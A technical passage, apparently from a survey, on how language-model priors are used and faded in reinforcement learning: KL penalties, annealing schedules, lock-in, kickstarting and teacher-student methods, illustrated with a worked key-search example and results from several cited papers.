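3. At each step of the next episode, follow the tilted policy for the optimistic values with probability $1 - 1/H$. Otherwise, take the action with the widest gap between its two values.

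At the end, LINVIT returns an even mixture of the tilted policies from all the episodes. (The printed formula for the uncertainty takes the larger of $2H$ and a shrinking term, so it would never fall below $2H$. The smaller of the two was presumably the intention.)

Step 3 addresses the lack of data that stops other agents from recovering. In a ten-step task, the agent spends a tenth of its steps on whatever it knows least about, regardless of the prior. The agent would try the oven even if the language model assigned that action zero probability. Whether the returned policy then searches the oven depends on $\lambda$.

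The main theorem assumes that $D(\pi^*)$ is at most some number $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a constant $C$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it sets

$$\lambda = \frac{\epsilon}{2\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}}, \qquad T = \frac{C H^6 S A^4 \log^2(HSA/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The returned policy's value is then within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof allows $\epsilon/2$ for learning errors and $\epsilon/2$ for the penalty, where the penalty term follows from substituting this $\lambda$ into the two-line bound.

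$\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ measures how wrong the prior is about the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know yet. Suppose a researcher wants to be within 0.1 of the optimum in the key game. The correct divergence of 4.61 gives $\lambda = 0.011$, and the agent searches the oven essentially every time. But a researcher who trusts the language model will assume that the desk is best, which gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.90) = 0.105$ and $\lambda = 0.47$. The agent then searches the oven about 5% of the time and loses 0.77. The more confident the prior is in its mistake, the higher the $\lambda$ this researcher will choose.

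An overestimate of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is safe, and mixing the prior with a uniform distribution is a simple way to get one. If a share $w$ of the probability goes equally to all $A$ actions, every action has a probability of at least $w/A$, and $D(\pi^*)$ can't exceed $H \ln(A/w)$. For the key game with $w = 0.1$, this limit is $\ln 30 = 3.4$, which gives $\lambda = 0.015$ without any knowledge of where the key is. Mixing also removes exclusion. However, it weakens the prior, and with many steps or actions the limit becomes large and $\lambda$ very small.

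Zhang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed is proportional to the divergence of the optimal policy from the prior. The $T$ printed in the theorem, in the version of February 2024, doesn't contain $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ at all. Their appendix shows what is missing. It bounds the learning error by

$$\frac{460\, S A^4 H^6 L^2}{T\lambda},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm. Requiring this to be at most $\epsilon/2$, with $\lambda = \epsilon/(2\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}})$, gives

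$$T \ge \frac{1840\, S A^4 H^6 L^2\, \epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}}{\epsilon^2}.$$

So the claim in the text follows from the appendix, but the theorem omits a factor. This factor matters when the prior is wrong. In the key game, the uniform prior has a divergence of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, so the corrected bound on the number of episodes is about four times as large with the language model's prior as with the uniform prior. The bound's absolute value has little practical meaning, since it comes to tens of billions of episodes even for one state, one step, three actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

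The paper also claims that LINVIT can find the optimal policy even when the language model's policy is poor. This is true in a limited sense. If the prior has full support, a low enough $\lambda$ lets the agent get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, given enough data. But the researcher has to choose that $\lambda$ in advance, and it stays fixed as the agent learns. If the prior excludes a necessary action, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is infinite, the formula sets $\lambda$ to zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

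### A bonus that cannot veto

The experiments in the paper use a simplified version, SLINVIT, which differs from LINVIT in more than speed. It plans a few actions at a time. From the current state, it makes $k$ copies of the agent, lets them carry out the language model's $k$ top suggestions, and repeats this $N$ times, producing $k^N$ short sequences. It then carries out the sequence with the highest

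$$\hat{V}(s_{\text{end}}) + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{N} p(a_h \mid s_h),$$

where $\hat V(s_{\text{end}})$ is an estimate of how good the final state is. The last term adds the probabilities themselves, whereas the KL penalty involves their logarithms. Zhang and colleagues made this change for stability, to keep the term on a scale similar to the reward.

A logarithm has no lower limit, so a sufficiently improbable action can score below any other action. But the bonus $\lambda p$ always lies between 0 and $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the true values, the desk scores $0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29$ and the oven scores $1.0 + 0.001 = 1.001$, so the oven ranks higher.

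| Score | Oven wins if $\lambda$ is below | Oven's score if its prior is zero |
|---|---|---|
| $Q + \lambda \ln p$ | 0.18 | $-\infty$ |
| $Q + \lambda p$ | 0.90 | 1.0 |

This makes a wrong prior much easier to overcome, but it also weakens the protection that a correct prior gives. If the agent overestimates the value of an absurd action by more than $\lambda$, the bonus can't rule it out. In SLINVIT, the shortlist of $k$ suggestions rules out such actions instead, but it can again leave out the best action.

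The value estimates don't come from accumulated experience either. For household tasks and a block-stacking puzzle, the language model writes a short program that computes the fraction of the goal's conditions already met, and a person checks the program once. For coding tasks, SLINVIT lets the language model finish the task several times and averages the reward. These averages estimate the reference policy's values, which can mislead the agent, as in the example from Zhou and colleagues.

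Zhang and colleagues tested SLINVIT on all 134 household tasks in an ALFWorld benchmark and on InterCode, where the agent writes database queries (SQL) or shell commands (Bash) and sees the results. They compared it with several ways of prompting the same models, GPT-3 on ALFWorld and GPT-3.5 on InterCode. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning before each action. In Reflexion, it learns from written notes on its failures, and in AdaPlanner, it revises a plan. The figures are success rates from 2024.

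| Method | ALFWorld | InterCode SQL | InterCode Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLINVIT | 97.0% | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| Reflexion | 92.5% | – | – |
| AdaPlanner | 91.8% | – | – |
| ReAct | 61.9% | 58.7% | 20.5% |
| Try Again | – | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Plan & Solve | – | 49.1% | 28.0% |

In ALFWorld, SLINVIT solved six more tasks than Reflexion. Its lead was larger on the hardest SQL problems, where it solved 50% and the best alternative solved 23%. The SQL lead depended partly on the number of samples allowed per problem. With at most ten, SLINVIT and ReAct were level at about 53%, and with 30, SLINVIT led by 64% to 54%. Estimating a value from the average of two attempts, instead of from a single attempt, raised overall SQL success from 70.6% to 73.9%.

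These results support looking ahead before acting. They are weak evidence for the penalty because SLINVIT has no KL term, learns no value function and can test a plan in a copy of the environment. The reported ablation varies the number of attempts rather than $\lambda$.

### Breaking ties between good policies

A fixed penalty is most useful where several policies earn the same reward and people prefer one of them. Hu and Sadigh used it this way in instructRL, which trains an agent to cooperate with people by following a plain-language instruction. In their cooperative game, Say-Select, five balls are each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the values and says a number, and Bob, who can't see them, picks up a ball or quits. A ball Bob has collected goes back on the table with a value of −1. Any code that lets Bob interpret Alice's numbers can earn the maximum, so ordinary Q-learning learns a different,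 arbitrary code in each run. A person would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names, and to quit when she repeats herself.

Hu and Sadigh gave the language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used its probabilities as Bob's prior. Their version of Q-learning, instructQ, updates toward

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_b \big[Q(s',b) + \lambda \ln p(b \mid s')\big],$$

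and the agent chooses its own actions by the same maximum, apart from occasional random moves. The chosen action is the most probable one under the tilted policy. The other version, instructPPO, adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ in each visited state to the loss of PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In both versions, the value estimates contain only the game's reward. An action is therefore not charged for penalties that follow later, which means that neither version optimises $J_\lambda$ exactly.

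With $\lambda = 0.25$ throughout, Alice and Bob settled on the intuitive code in all ten runs. Bob learned to quit when Alice repeated a number, although the language model could not detect repetitions because the prompt contained only her latest number. Picking up the ball after a repetition scores 1 point less than quitting, and that difference outweighs prior odds of up to $e^{1/0.25}$, or about 55 to 1, in favour of picking it up. Bob's random moves, 15% of the total, ensured that he tried quitting.

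The same setting would fail in the key game, where the oven comes to rank above the desk only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.18. An instructQ agent with $\lambda = 0.25$ would search the desk whenever it wasn't moving at random.

Hanabi was the larger test. Two players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or rank so that the partner can play cards in the right order, and the maximum score is 25 points. Experienced players often reserve one type of hint for playable cards and the other for cards worth saving. Either type can mark the playable cards, as long as both players follow the same convention. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention, and started all training from an agent that could already play the game but had no convention.

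Both instructQ and instructPPO lower $\lambda$ during training. For instructQ, it starts at 0.15 and halves every 50,000 batches of games, over 250,000 batches. For instructPPO, it falls from 0.05 to 0.01 over the first 250,000 batches and stays there for another 500,000. Even the initial values are small. In the instructQ prior, a move that the language model approves is only $e$ times as probable as one it rejects, so approval gives a move an advantage of 0.15 points at the start and less than 0.01 at the end. This can decide between nearly equal moves but has little effect on any others.

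Even a small $\lambda$ lets the prior decide between actions of equal value, with almost no loss of reward. The tilted policy multiplies the prior probabilities of two such actions by the same factor, $e^{Q/\lambda}$, so they keep their prior odds at every $\lambda$. If the drawer in the key game also held a key worth 1, the agent would choose the drawer over the oven by 9 to 1 whether $\lambda$ was 0.1 or 0.001, while its searches of the desk would disappear. In practice $\lambda$ can't be arbitrarily small for an agent that takes the maximum, because errors in its value estimates would break the tie instead.

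| Training method | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 |
| instructQ, colour | 23.78 |
| instructQ, rank | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 |
| instructPPO, colour | 24.25 |
| instructPPO, rank | 24.10 |

The instructions lowered the agents' scores by at most 0.18 points, and the agents relied heavily on the type of hint they had been told to use. Ten people then played one game each with the Q-learning agent, with an instructQ agent whose instruction they had not seen, and with the other instructQ agent after reading its instruction. The average scores were 9.8, 7.8 and 18.7, and the players lost five, six and one of the ten games. The prior gave the agent a convention simple enough to describe in a few sentences, but people played better with the agent only after reading the description. With ten games per condition and standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the size of the gain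 is uncertain.

The prior needed only rough accuracy. A simpler instruction led GPT-3.5 to misjudge about 3% of the moves, and agents trained with the resulting prior scored within 0.06 points of the others when the two kinds played together. Randomly reversing 10 to 15% of the judgements also made no noticeable difference. These tests measure whether the agent learns the intended convention, not whether it can find a good action that the prior opposes.

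The timing of the penalty mattered more. Hu and Sadigh added $\lambda \ln p$ to the values of a finished Q-learning agent without further training. The agent's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as $\lambda$ grew, and its score with the instructQ agents rose by less than 0.2 points at best. The likely reason is that the ties no longer existed. The agent had learned its values with a partner who followed the existing convention, so moves from another convention were worse.

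### Confidence in unfamiliar states

The examples so far treat the prior as one fixed distribution, but a reference policy can be reliable in familiar states and badly overconfident elsewhere. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots. Their reference policies came from expert demonstrations, not from a language model, and their actions were continuous quantities such as joint movements. In each state, the reference policy was a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$. The divergence of an agent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

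$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The KL divergence has the variance of the reference policy, $\sigma_0^2$, in a denominator. If the agent's mean differs from the reference mean by 0.5, this adds 12.5 to the divergence when $\sigma_0^2$ is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradients used for learning also grow without limit as $\sigma_0^2$ approaches zero.

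Neural networks trained on the demonstrations had this fault. Their variance was small near the demonstrated states and collapsed toward zero away from them, where it should have been large. The penalty was therefore heaviest in the states where the reference policy had the least data.

To isolate the effect, the researchers fixed the means of a reference policy that reached 60% of optimal performance and reduced only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients exploded, and the agent's reward stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

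Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent toward poor actions in unfamiliar states. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises with distance from its data. They tested it on opening a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, using 25 demonstrations. The reference policies they compared had the same means and differed only in their variances. Following the means alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Agents whose reference variance came from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while those using the Gaussian process's variance succeeded close to 100% of the time. An overconfident reference can therefore make the agent perform far worse than if it had copied the reference.

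The effect should be milder for a language model's prior over a list of actions. Choosing an action of probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln(1/p)$, which rises only from $4.6\lambda$ to $13.8\lambda$ as $p$ falls from 0.01 to one in a million. But the experiments give reason for caution about the uniform mixture suggested for LINVIT because, like a minimum variance, it limits the penalty everywhere without weakening the prior specifically where the language model is unreliable.

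*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) fine-tunes a language model with a KL penalty that varies by state, weighting each term by how certain the original model was. This leaves the agent freer to explore where the original model was uncertain, and the method outperformed the standard penalty in the paper's experiments. It doesn't address overconfidence, a limitation noted in the paper. If the prior wrongly put 0.90 on the desk, it would count as certain, and the agent would face nearly the full penalty in that state.

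## Fading the prior on a timetable

A fixed prior strength has to suit the whole of training. Early on, a high $\lambda$ keeps the agent from wasting attempts on absurd actions. Once its value estimates are good, the same $\lambda$ holds it back. *Annealing* means reducing $\lambda$ during learning, and the simplest way is to follow a timetable that the researcher sets in advance. If $\lambda_0$ is the starting strength and $t$ counts rounds, the common timetables are

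$$\text{linear: } \lambda_t = \lambda_0 \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{t}{N}\right), \qquad \text{exponential: } \lambda_t = \lambda_0\, 2^{-t/h},$$

$$\text{cut-off: } \lambda_t = \lambda_0 \text{ if } t < N, \text{ and } 0 \text{ afterwards}.$$

A linear schedule lowers $\lambda$ to zero at round $N$. An exponential schedule halves $\lambda$ every $h$ rounds, so $\lambda$ never reaches zero. Hu and Sadigh used this schedule for instructQ in Hanabi. A cut-off keeps the prior at full strength until round $N$ and then removes it.

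Methods that multiply the prior by another score have no $\lambda$ to reduce, but they can raise the prior to a power $\kappa$ that falls from 1 to 0, so that an action's score is $p(a)^{\kappa}$ times the other factor. If the other factor in the key game is the true value, the oven scores higher than the desk once $\kappa$ is below $\ln 5 / \ln 90$, or about 0.36. Fading helps only if the remaining factor contains information about the task. In SayCan, all three places would be left with an affordance of 0.95, so the robot would have no reason to prefer any of them.

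### What reaching zero guarantees

At $\lambda = 0$, the penalised objective $J_\lambda$ is just the expected reward, so the policy that maximises it is also the best policy for the task. If the prior has full support, the loss in expected reward shrinks smoothly to zero as $\lambda$ does, because it is at most $\lambda$ times the divergence of the optimal policy from the prior. But if the prior excludes the oven, the agent can choose it only when $\lambda$ is exactly zero and actions are chosen by value, and an exponential schedule never reaches zero.

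This guarantee covers only the objective. The agent may never have tried the best action, and its value estimate can be badly wrong even when it pursues the right objective.

### Lock-in

Take again the agent that has learned the values of the desk and the drawer but still estimates the untried oven at zero. Its tilted policy searches the oven with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{0.90\,e^{0.2/\lambda} + 0.09\,e^{0.1/\lambda} + 0.01}.$$

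| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search of the oven in about | 121 rounds | 146 rounds | 690 rounds | 5,000 rounds | 2 million rounds |

These searches become rarer as $\lambda$ falls, and if $\lambda$ reaches zero before the first of these searches, the agent searches the desk forever. This is *lock-in*, where the agent still avoids the best action after the prior is gone because the prior kept it from ever trying that action.

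The chance of lock-in depends on the schedule's shape as well as its length. The next table gives the chance that the agent never searches the oven when $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ and there is no other source of exploration. The exponential schedule halves $\lambda$ five times in the stated number of rounds, then keeps halving it at the same rate indefinitely.

| Length of schedule | Cut-off | Linear | Exponential |
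|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| 500 rounds | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |

The cut-off does best here because it never passes through a period of low $\lambda$, when the agent almost stops searching the oven. The exponential schedule does worst, and playing longer doesn't help. If $\lambda$ halves every 100 rounds, the expected number of oven searches before the first success is only about one, even if the game never ends.

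But a late cut-off loses a lot of reward. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent first searches the oven after 146 rounds on average. Its value estimate for the oven is then correct, at 1, but it searches the oven only 4.8% of the time until $\lambda$ falls. If the cut-off comes at round 1,000, the agent loses about 0.77 in reward per round for about 850 rounds, or roughly 650 in total. With a linear schedule of the same length, the agent would start to search the oven more often than the desk at about round 640.

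Separate exploration makes lock-in temporary. If the agent picks a place at random in 5% of rounds, it searches the oven at least about once every 60 rounds on average, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Once it finds the key, these random picks lower its average reward by about 0.03 per round, and it can phase them out.

Another remedy is to control the weight of the prior and the randomness of the agent's choices separately. In the tilted policy, $\lambda$ sets both, so reducing it makes the agent greedier as well as less dependent on the prior. A policy proportional to $p(a)^{\kappa} e^{Q(a)/\tau}$ separates them, with $\kappa$ setting the weight of the prior and $\tau$ only the randomness. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.5, the agent searches the untried oven once in 146 rounds at $\kappa = 1$, once in 19 at $\kappa = 0.5$, and about once in four at $\kappa = 0$. The agent should then reduce $\tau$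 too, because at 0.5 it would choose the oven only 73% of the time even after learning its value.

If the agent instead starts by assuming that every untried place is worth 1, the untried oven scores higher than the desk once $\lambda$ falls below 0.18. An optimistic agent therefore tries the oven under the same schedule that keeps a pessimistic agent at the desk. Optimistic starting values require a reasonable guess at the highest possible reward, and they also lead the agent to try all the actions that the prior rightly discouraged.

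### G-learning

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) presents an early algorithm that fades a prior, intended mainly to correct a bias in Q-learning rather than to use common sense. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because taking the maximum favors overestimates. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Q-learning uses that maximum in its updates, which spreads the error to earlier states, and later has to unlearn it.

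Their algorithm, G-learning, updates its estimate $G(s,a)$ toward

$$r + \gamma\, \lambda \ln \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\, e^{G(s',a')/\lambda}.$$

The second term is the soft value from the soft Bellman equations, with a discount. When $\lambda$ is very large, it is the average of the next state's estimates under the prior, and the noise largely cancels out. When $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes the maximum, as in Q-learning. Fox and colleagues argue that at each update some intermediate $\lambda$ would add no bias, but their argument doesn't show how to find it. In practice they use

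$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{kt}$$

and choose the constant $k$ from five trial runs.

Under this schedule, the tilted policy's log-odds change by a constant amount per round, much as a Bayesian belief's do. If the agent knows all three values in the key game, each round adds $0.8k$ to the log-odds of the oven against the desk. If it has never searched the oven, each round subtracts $0.2k$, although the agent has learned nothing new about the oven. The timetable advances every round, including rounds that provide no evidence about the action in question.

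Fox and colleagues prove that G-learning converges to the right values for any fixed $\lambda$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The algorithm doesn't ensure this, so exploration must again be handled separately.

G-learning was tested on an 8-by-8 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and sometimes slid sideways. In the two versions where the cost of each step was noisy, G-learning learned more accurate values and a better policy than Q-learning and four other algorithms. Updating toward the prior throughout also beat Q-learning at first but later fell behind. The best schedule faded the prior more slowly when costs were noisier. After 250,000 updates, $\lambda$ was 0.004 with fixed costs, and 0.04 and 0.08 in the noisy versions.

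These results support fading as a way to handle noise, but they don't show whether it helps an agent recover from an incorrect prior. Fox and colleagues warn that such a prior can hinder learning, yet they used a uniform prior in every experiment. On the grid, they also picked each state and action to update at random, so the agent could not avoid any action for long.

### Kickstarting

The effect of the schedule itself is clearest in Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their prior is a *teacher*, an agent that has already trained on the same tasks, and the new agent is its *student*. At update $k$, the student minimises

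$$\ell_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S), \qquad H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \ln \pi_S(a \mid s),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi_S$ the student's. The student chooses its own actions, and the second term compares the two policies in the states it reaches.

For a fixed teacher, this term differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant, so it gives some protection against lock-in. In the key game with an untried oven and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best policy under the forward penalty searches the oven about once in 490 rounds, compared with once in 5,000 under the reverse penalty. Schmitt and colleagues' loss also includes a bonus for randomness, which encourages the student to explore beyond the teacher's advice.

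The students trained on 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. Their teacher was a smaller neural network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of experience, on a scale where 100 means human performance on every task.

| Weight on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
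| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student stopped improving about where the teacher had. With the best schedules it passed the teacher by about 20 points and also beat the agent that had no teacher. Fading too slowly wasted most of this advantage. The student with the slowest schedule had 6 billion frames to itself after the teacher's influence ended, but still finished slightly below the agent that had never had a teacher. (Each score averages the three best agents in a group that trained in parallel, so a gap of one or two points means little.)

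A researcher could not have picked the right schedule from the early results. After 1 billion frames, every student with a teacher scored between 39 and 42, but their final scores ranged from 41 to 61. The automatic method avoids this guesswork by training many agents at once and periodically copying the settings of the better ones. It is an early case of fading in response to results, and it reduced the weight almost to zero by about 2 billion frames.

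A teacher can also give a student experience it would otherwise never get. In one task, the agent must find and tag a single opponent in a maze. Encounters are so rare that neither the agent without a teacher nor a specialist trained only on this task learned anything. Another specialist had learned a version with three opponents. A student trained with specialist teachers for all the tasks mastered both versions.

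Still, most of these teachers were good at their tasks. The experiments show that a student can surpass a competent but limited teacher, which is easier than recovering from a prior that steers the student away from the best action.

### Language models as teachers

In *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the trained teacher with a language model. Their method, LLM4Teach, adds the same kind of term to the PPO algorithm's loss and gradually reduces its weight. The student is a small network that can act without the language model after training. Zhou, Hu and colleagues report that further training on the task's own reward enabled the student to outperform its teacher.

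The form of the teacher's advice matters as well as its timing. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, trained an agent to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. At each step the agent picks an action, such as isolating or restoring a machine, and the machine to apply it to. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter language model with extra training on cybersecurity text. It was the best of four candidates on a set of 100 questions about what to do next, but scored only 45.5 out of 100.

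Tholl and colleagues applied the teacher's advice in two ways at once. A mask scaled down the probability of every action the teacher had not recommended, and an extra loss term trained the agent to give the recommended action a higher probability. Both stayed at full strength for 32 episodes, then lost a quarter of that strength every eight episodes and reached zero at episode 64.

The agent needed both the mask and the loss term. An earlier test, with a trained agent as the teacher, kept the mask but replaced the loss term with an extra input that told the student what the teacher recommended. The student did well with the mask but did worse than an agent with no teacher once the mask was removed. A mask changes what the student does during guidance, but the student doesn't necessarily learn to act that way without it.

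When the language model teacher recommended a single action per step, its student became far too certain. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, the student put 99.96% of its probability on one action in an example state. An agent trained without a teacher for 10,000 episodes put only 55% on its most likely action. The student became so certain because the loss term is lowest when the recommended action has a probability of 1. In the key game, the recommendation "search the desk" would train the agent toward never searching the oven, although the language model assigns that action a probability of 1%.

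The student then trained on the language model's full distribution, computed by multiplying the model's probabilities for each pair of action word and machine name and normalising the results. After guidance ended at episode 64, this student earned an average reward of about 68, compared with about 59 for the student that had received single recommendations. The student with the full distribution started at about 55, and an agent without a teacher started at about 25. The unaided agent caught up after about 4,800 episodes, and the two then performed about equally well. The figures are averages over ten runs.

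The language model therefore kept the agent ahead for a long time early in training, but the advantage did not last. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation* (2025) also trains its student on action probabilities instead of single actions, partly to keep the student from overfitting to the teacher.

*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) points out that overconfidence is worse for a student that asks for help only when it is uncertain. When the student copies a wrong suggestion, it becomes more certain of the mistake and stops asking.

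Fading the prior also lowers performance when the prior is better than anything the agent has yet learned from reward. In the same network simulator, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared a student whose guidance faded gradually with one that learned to imitate the language model and then stopped learning. Both performed about equally well at first. The first student got noticeably worse as it learned from the simulator's reward, and ended up level with an agent that had no teacher. The second stayed stable for 50,000 episodes, and the unaided agent overtook it only briefly, at some points after episode 23,000.

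Poor advice from a language model does not always do lasting damage. In *CAMEL* (2025), language models wrote short programs that restricted the movements of simulated walking robots, and poor programs neither helped nor harmed the robots significantly. These robots receive a reward at every step, so they can quickly learn whether a movement works. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task gets much less feedback to correct poor advice.

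### When does guidance start to hurt?

The kickstarting results suggest that after some point a teacher does more harm than good. Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, tried to derive that point. They studied GRPO, an algorithm that trains a language model on problems with checkable answers and scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts. The guidance consists of hints, such as worked solutions, that change the model's attempts. Each training update gives weight $1-w$ to attempts made without hints and $w$ to attempts made with them.

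Their argument weighs two kinds of error. An update from ordinary attempts is right on average but noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$. Hints make the update biased, because the model learns from attempts it would not have made on its own. Let $R$ be the largest possible reward and $\delta$ the largest total variation distance between the model's answers with and without hints. The paper bounds the bias by $w R \delta \sqrt{T}$ and derives the weight

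$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + R^2\delta^2 T},$$

which falls as $T$ grows. It also gives a crossover at $T^* = \sigma/(R\delta)$, after which guidance is supposed to hurt.

The derivation assumes that the model's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that $\delta$ stays bounded during training, that rewards are bounded, and that the updates have a bounded mean square. Rewards are automatically bounded when answers are right or wrong. The bound on $\delta$ holds trivially at $\delta = 1$, since total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so it is useful only if $\delta$ stays small. The proof also treats $R$ as a limit on the score of an attempt, but GRPO divides each score by the group's standard deviation, so a single correct answer among 16 attempts scores 3.9 when the largest reward is 1.

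More seriously, $T$ is the number of tokens per answer in the bound on the bias but the number of training steps in the crossover. Longer answers would justify a lower weight on hints, but the proof gives no reason to lower the weight as training goes on.

The formulas are also inconsistent. If $\sigma = 1$, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, guidance supposedly begins to hurt at step 10, the crossover, but $w^*$ still gives it 91% of the weight there. And $w^*$ is twice the weight that minimises the paper's error bound, because the derivation drops a $\sigma^2$. For example, when $\delta = 0$, hints change nothing, so the two halves of the update are equally good and averaging them halves the variance, but the printed formula puts all the weight on the attempts with hints.

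The experiments test whether a decaying weight works better than a fixed one. A 7-billion-parameter language model was trained for mathematics, and its accuracy was measured on two sets of competition problems.

| Weight on guidance | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying, by the formula | 72.6% | 36.7% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 70.4% | 33.8% |
| Fixed at 1 | 70.2% | 33.5% |
| No guidance | 66.0% | 27.3% |

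The decaying weight did best, but its lead over a fixed weight of 0.5 was less than one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Torres and colleagues found that the measured error of the updates correlated strongly with their prediction ($r = 0.94$), which supports the general form of the bound. They did not measure smoothness, and they did not test the predicted crossover by removing the guidance at that point or shortly before and after it. Some of the reported figures can't be right as described. One table gives the computing time that each method needed to reach 50% on AIME 2024, although no method in the paper scored above 36.7%.

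A simpler calculation shows why a crossover should exist. Suppose a language model's guess implies a value of 0.2 for searching the oven, the true value is 1, and the reward of each search has a standard deviation of 1. The guess has a squared error of 0.64 however long the agent plays, while the average reward from $n$ searches has an expected squared error of $1/n$. The agent's own data therefore give a better estimate on average after two searches. But a wrong prior can delay even the first search by thousands of rounds, so the crossover depends on how often the agent has tried the action, which a timetable doesn't measure.

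## Letting evidence reduce or revise the prior

A fixed schedule weakens the prior even if the agent has learned nothing new about the action that matters. The alternative is to set the prior's strength from evidence, mainly how much reward the agent earns, how often it has tried an action, and how uncertain it is about the action's value. If the prior is wrong, each of these signals is unreliable to some degree, because the prior influences which evidence the agent collects.

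### Fading as reward accumulates

A natural rule keeps the prior while the agent does badly and removes it as the agent improves:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \left(1 - \frac{\bar R_t}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\bar R_t$ is the average reward over recent rounds and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the key game with $\lambda_0 = 0.5$, an agent that mostly searches the desk earns about 0.19 per round, so $\lambda$ falls only to 0.40. At that strength the agent still searches the untried oven about once in 160 rounds, and it eventually learns that the oven is worth 1.

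This discovery hardly changes what the agent does. $\lambda$ settles at 0.37, where the agent searches the oven 8% of the time and earns 0.26 per round. The low reward keeps the prior strong, which in turn keeps the reward low. The rule would remove the prior only if something else first pushed $\lambda$ below about 0.16.

If the prior keeps the agent from ever finding the reward, the prior never fades. Suppose the desk and drawer are empty and the prior excludes the oven. The agent then earns nothing, and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5. In a long task, a prior that excludes no actions can be almost as bad. If a task takes ten correct actions and the prior gives each of them a probability of 0.01, an attempt that follows the prior succeeds with probability $10^{-20}$, so in practice the agent never earns the reward that would start the fading.

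If the prior fades with the total reward so far instead of the recent average, it fades even when the agent has learned nothing about the oven, because the desk gives a reward of 0.2 per round and the total keeps growing. The rule then acts like a fixed schedule and can end in lock-in. A third option is to fade the prior when reward stops improving. This would help an agent stuck at 0.19, but it would also remove a good prior on a hard task, where reward can stay flat for a long time.

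Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, compared fading by results with fixed weights and preset schedules. They trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. For each such problem, the model reads a reference solution, writes four hints, and makes eight new attempts with each hint. Let $u$ be the share of problems on which every unaided attempt failed and $m$ the share with mixed results, both smoothed over recent updates. The learning signal from the hinted attempts gets the weight

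$$\beta = \kappa \left(\frac{u}{u+m}\right)^{\gamma},$$

with a maximum of 1. The best setting of $\gamma$ was 5. With $\kappa = 1$, the weight is then 0.33 when $u$ is four times $m$, and 0.03 when the two are equal.

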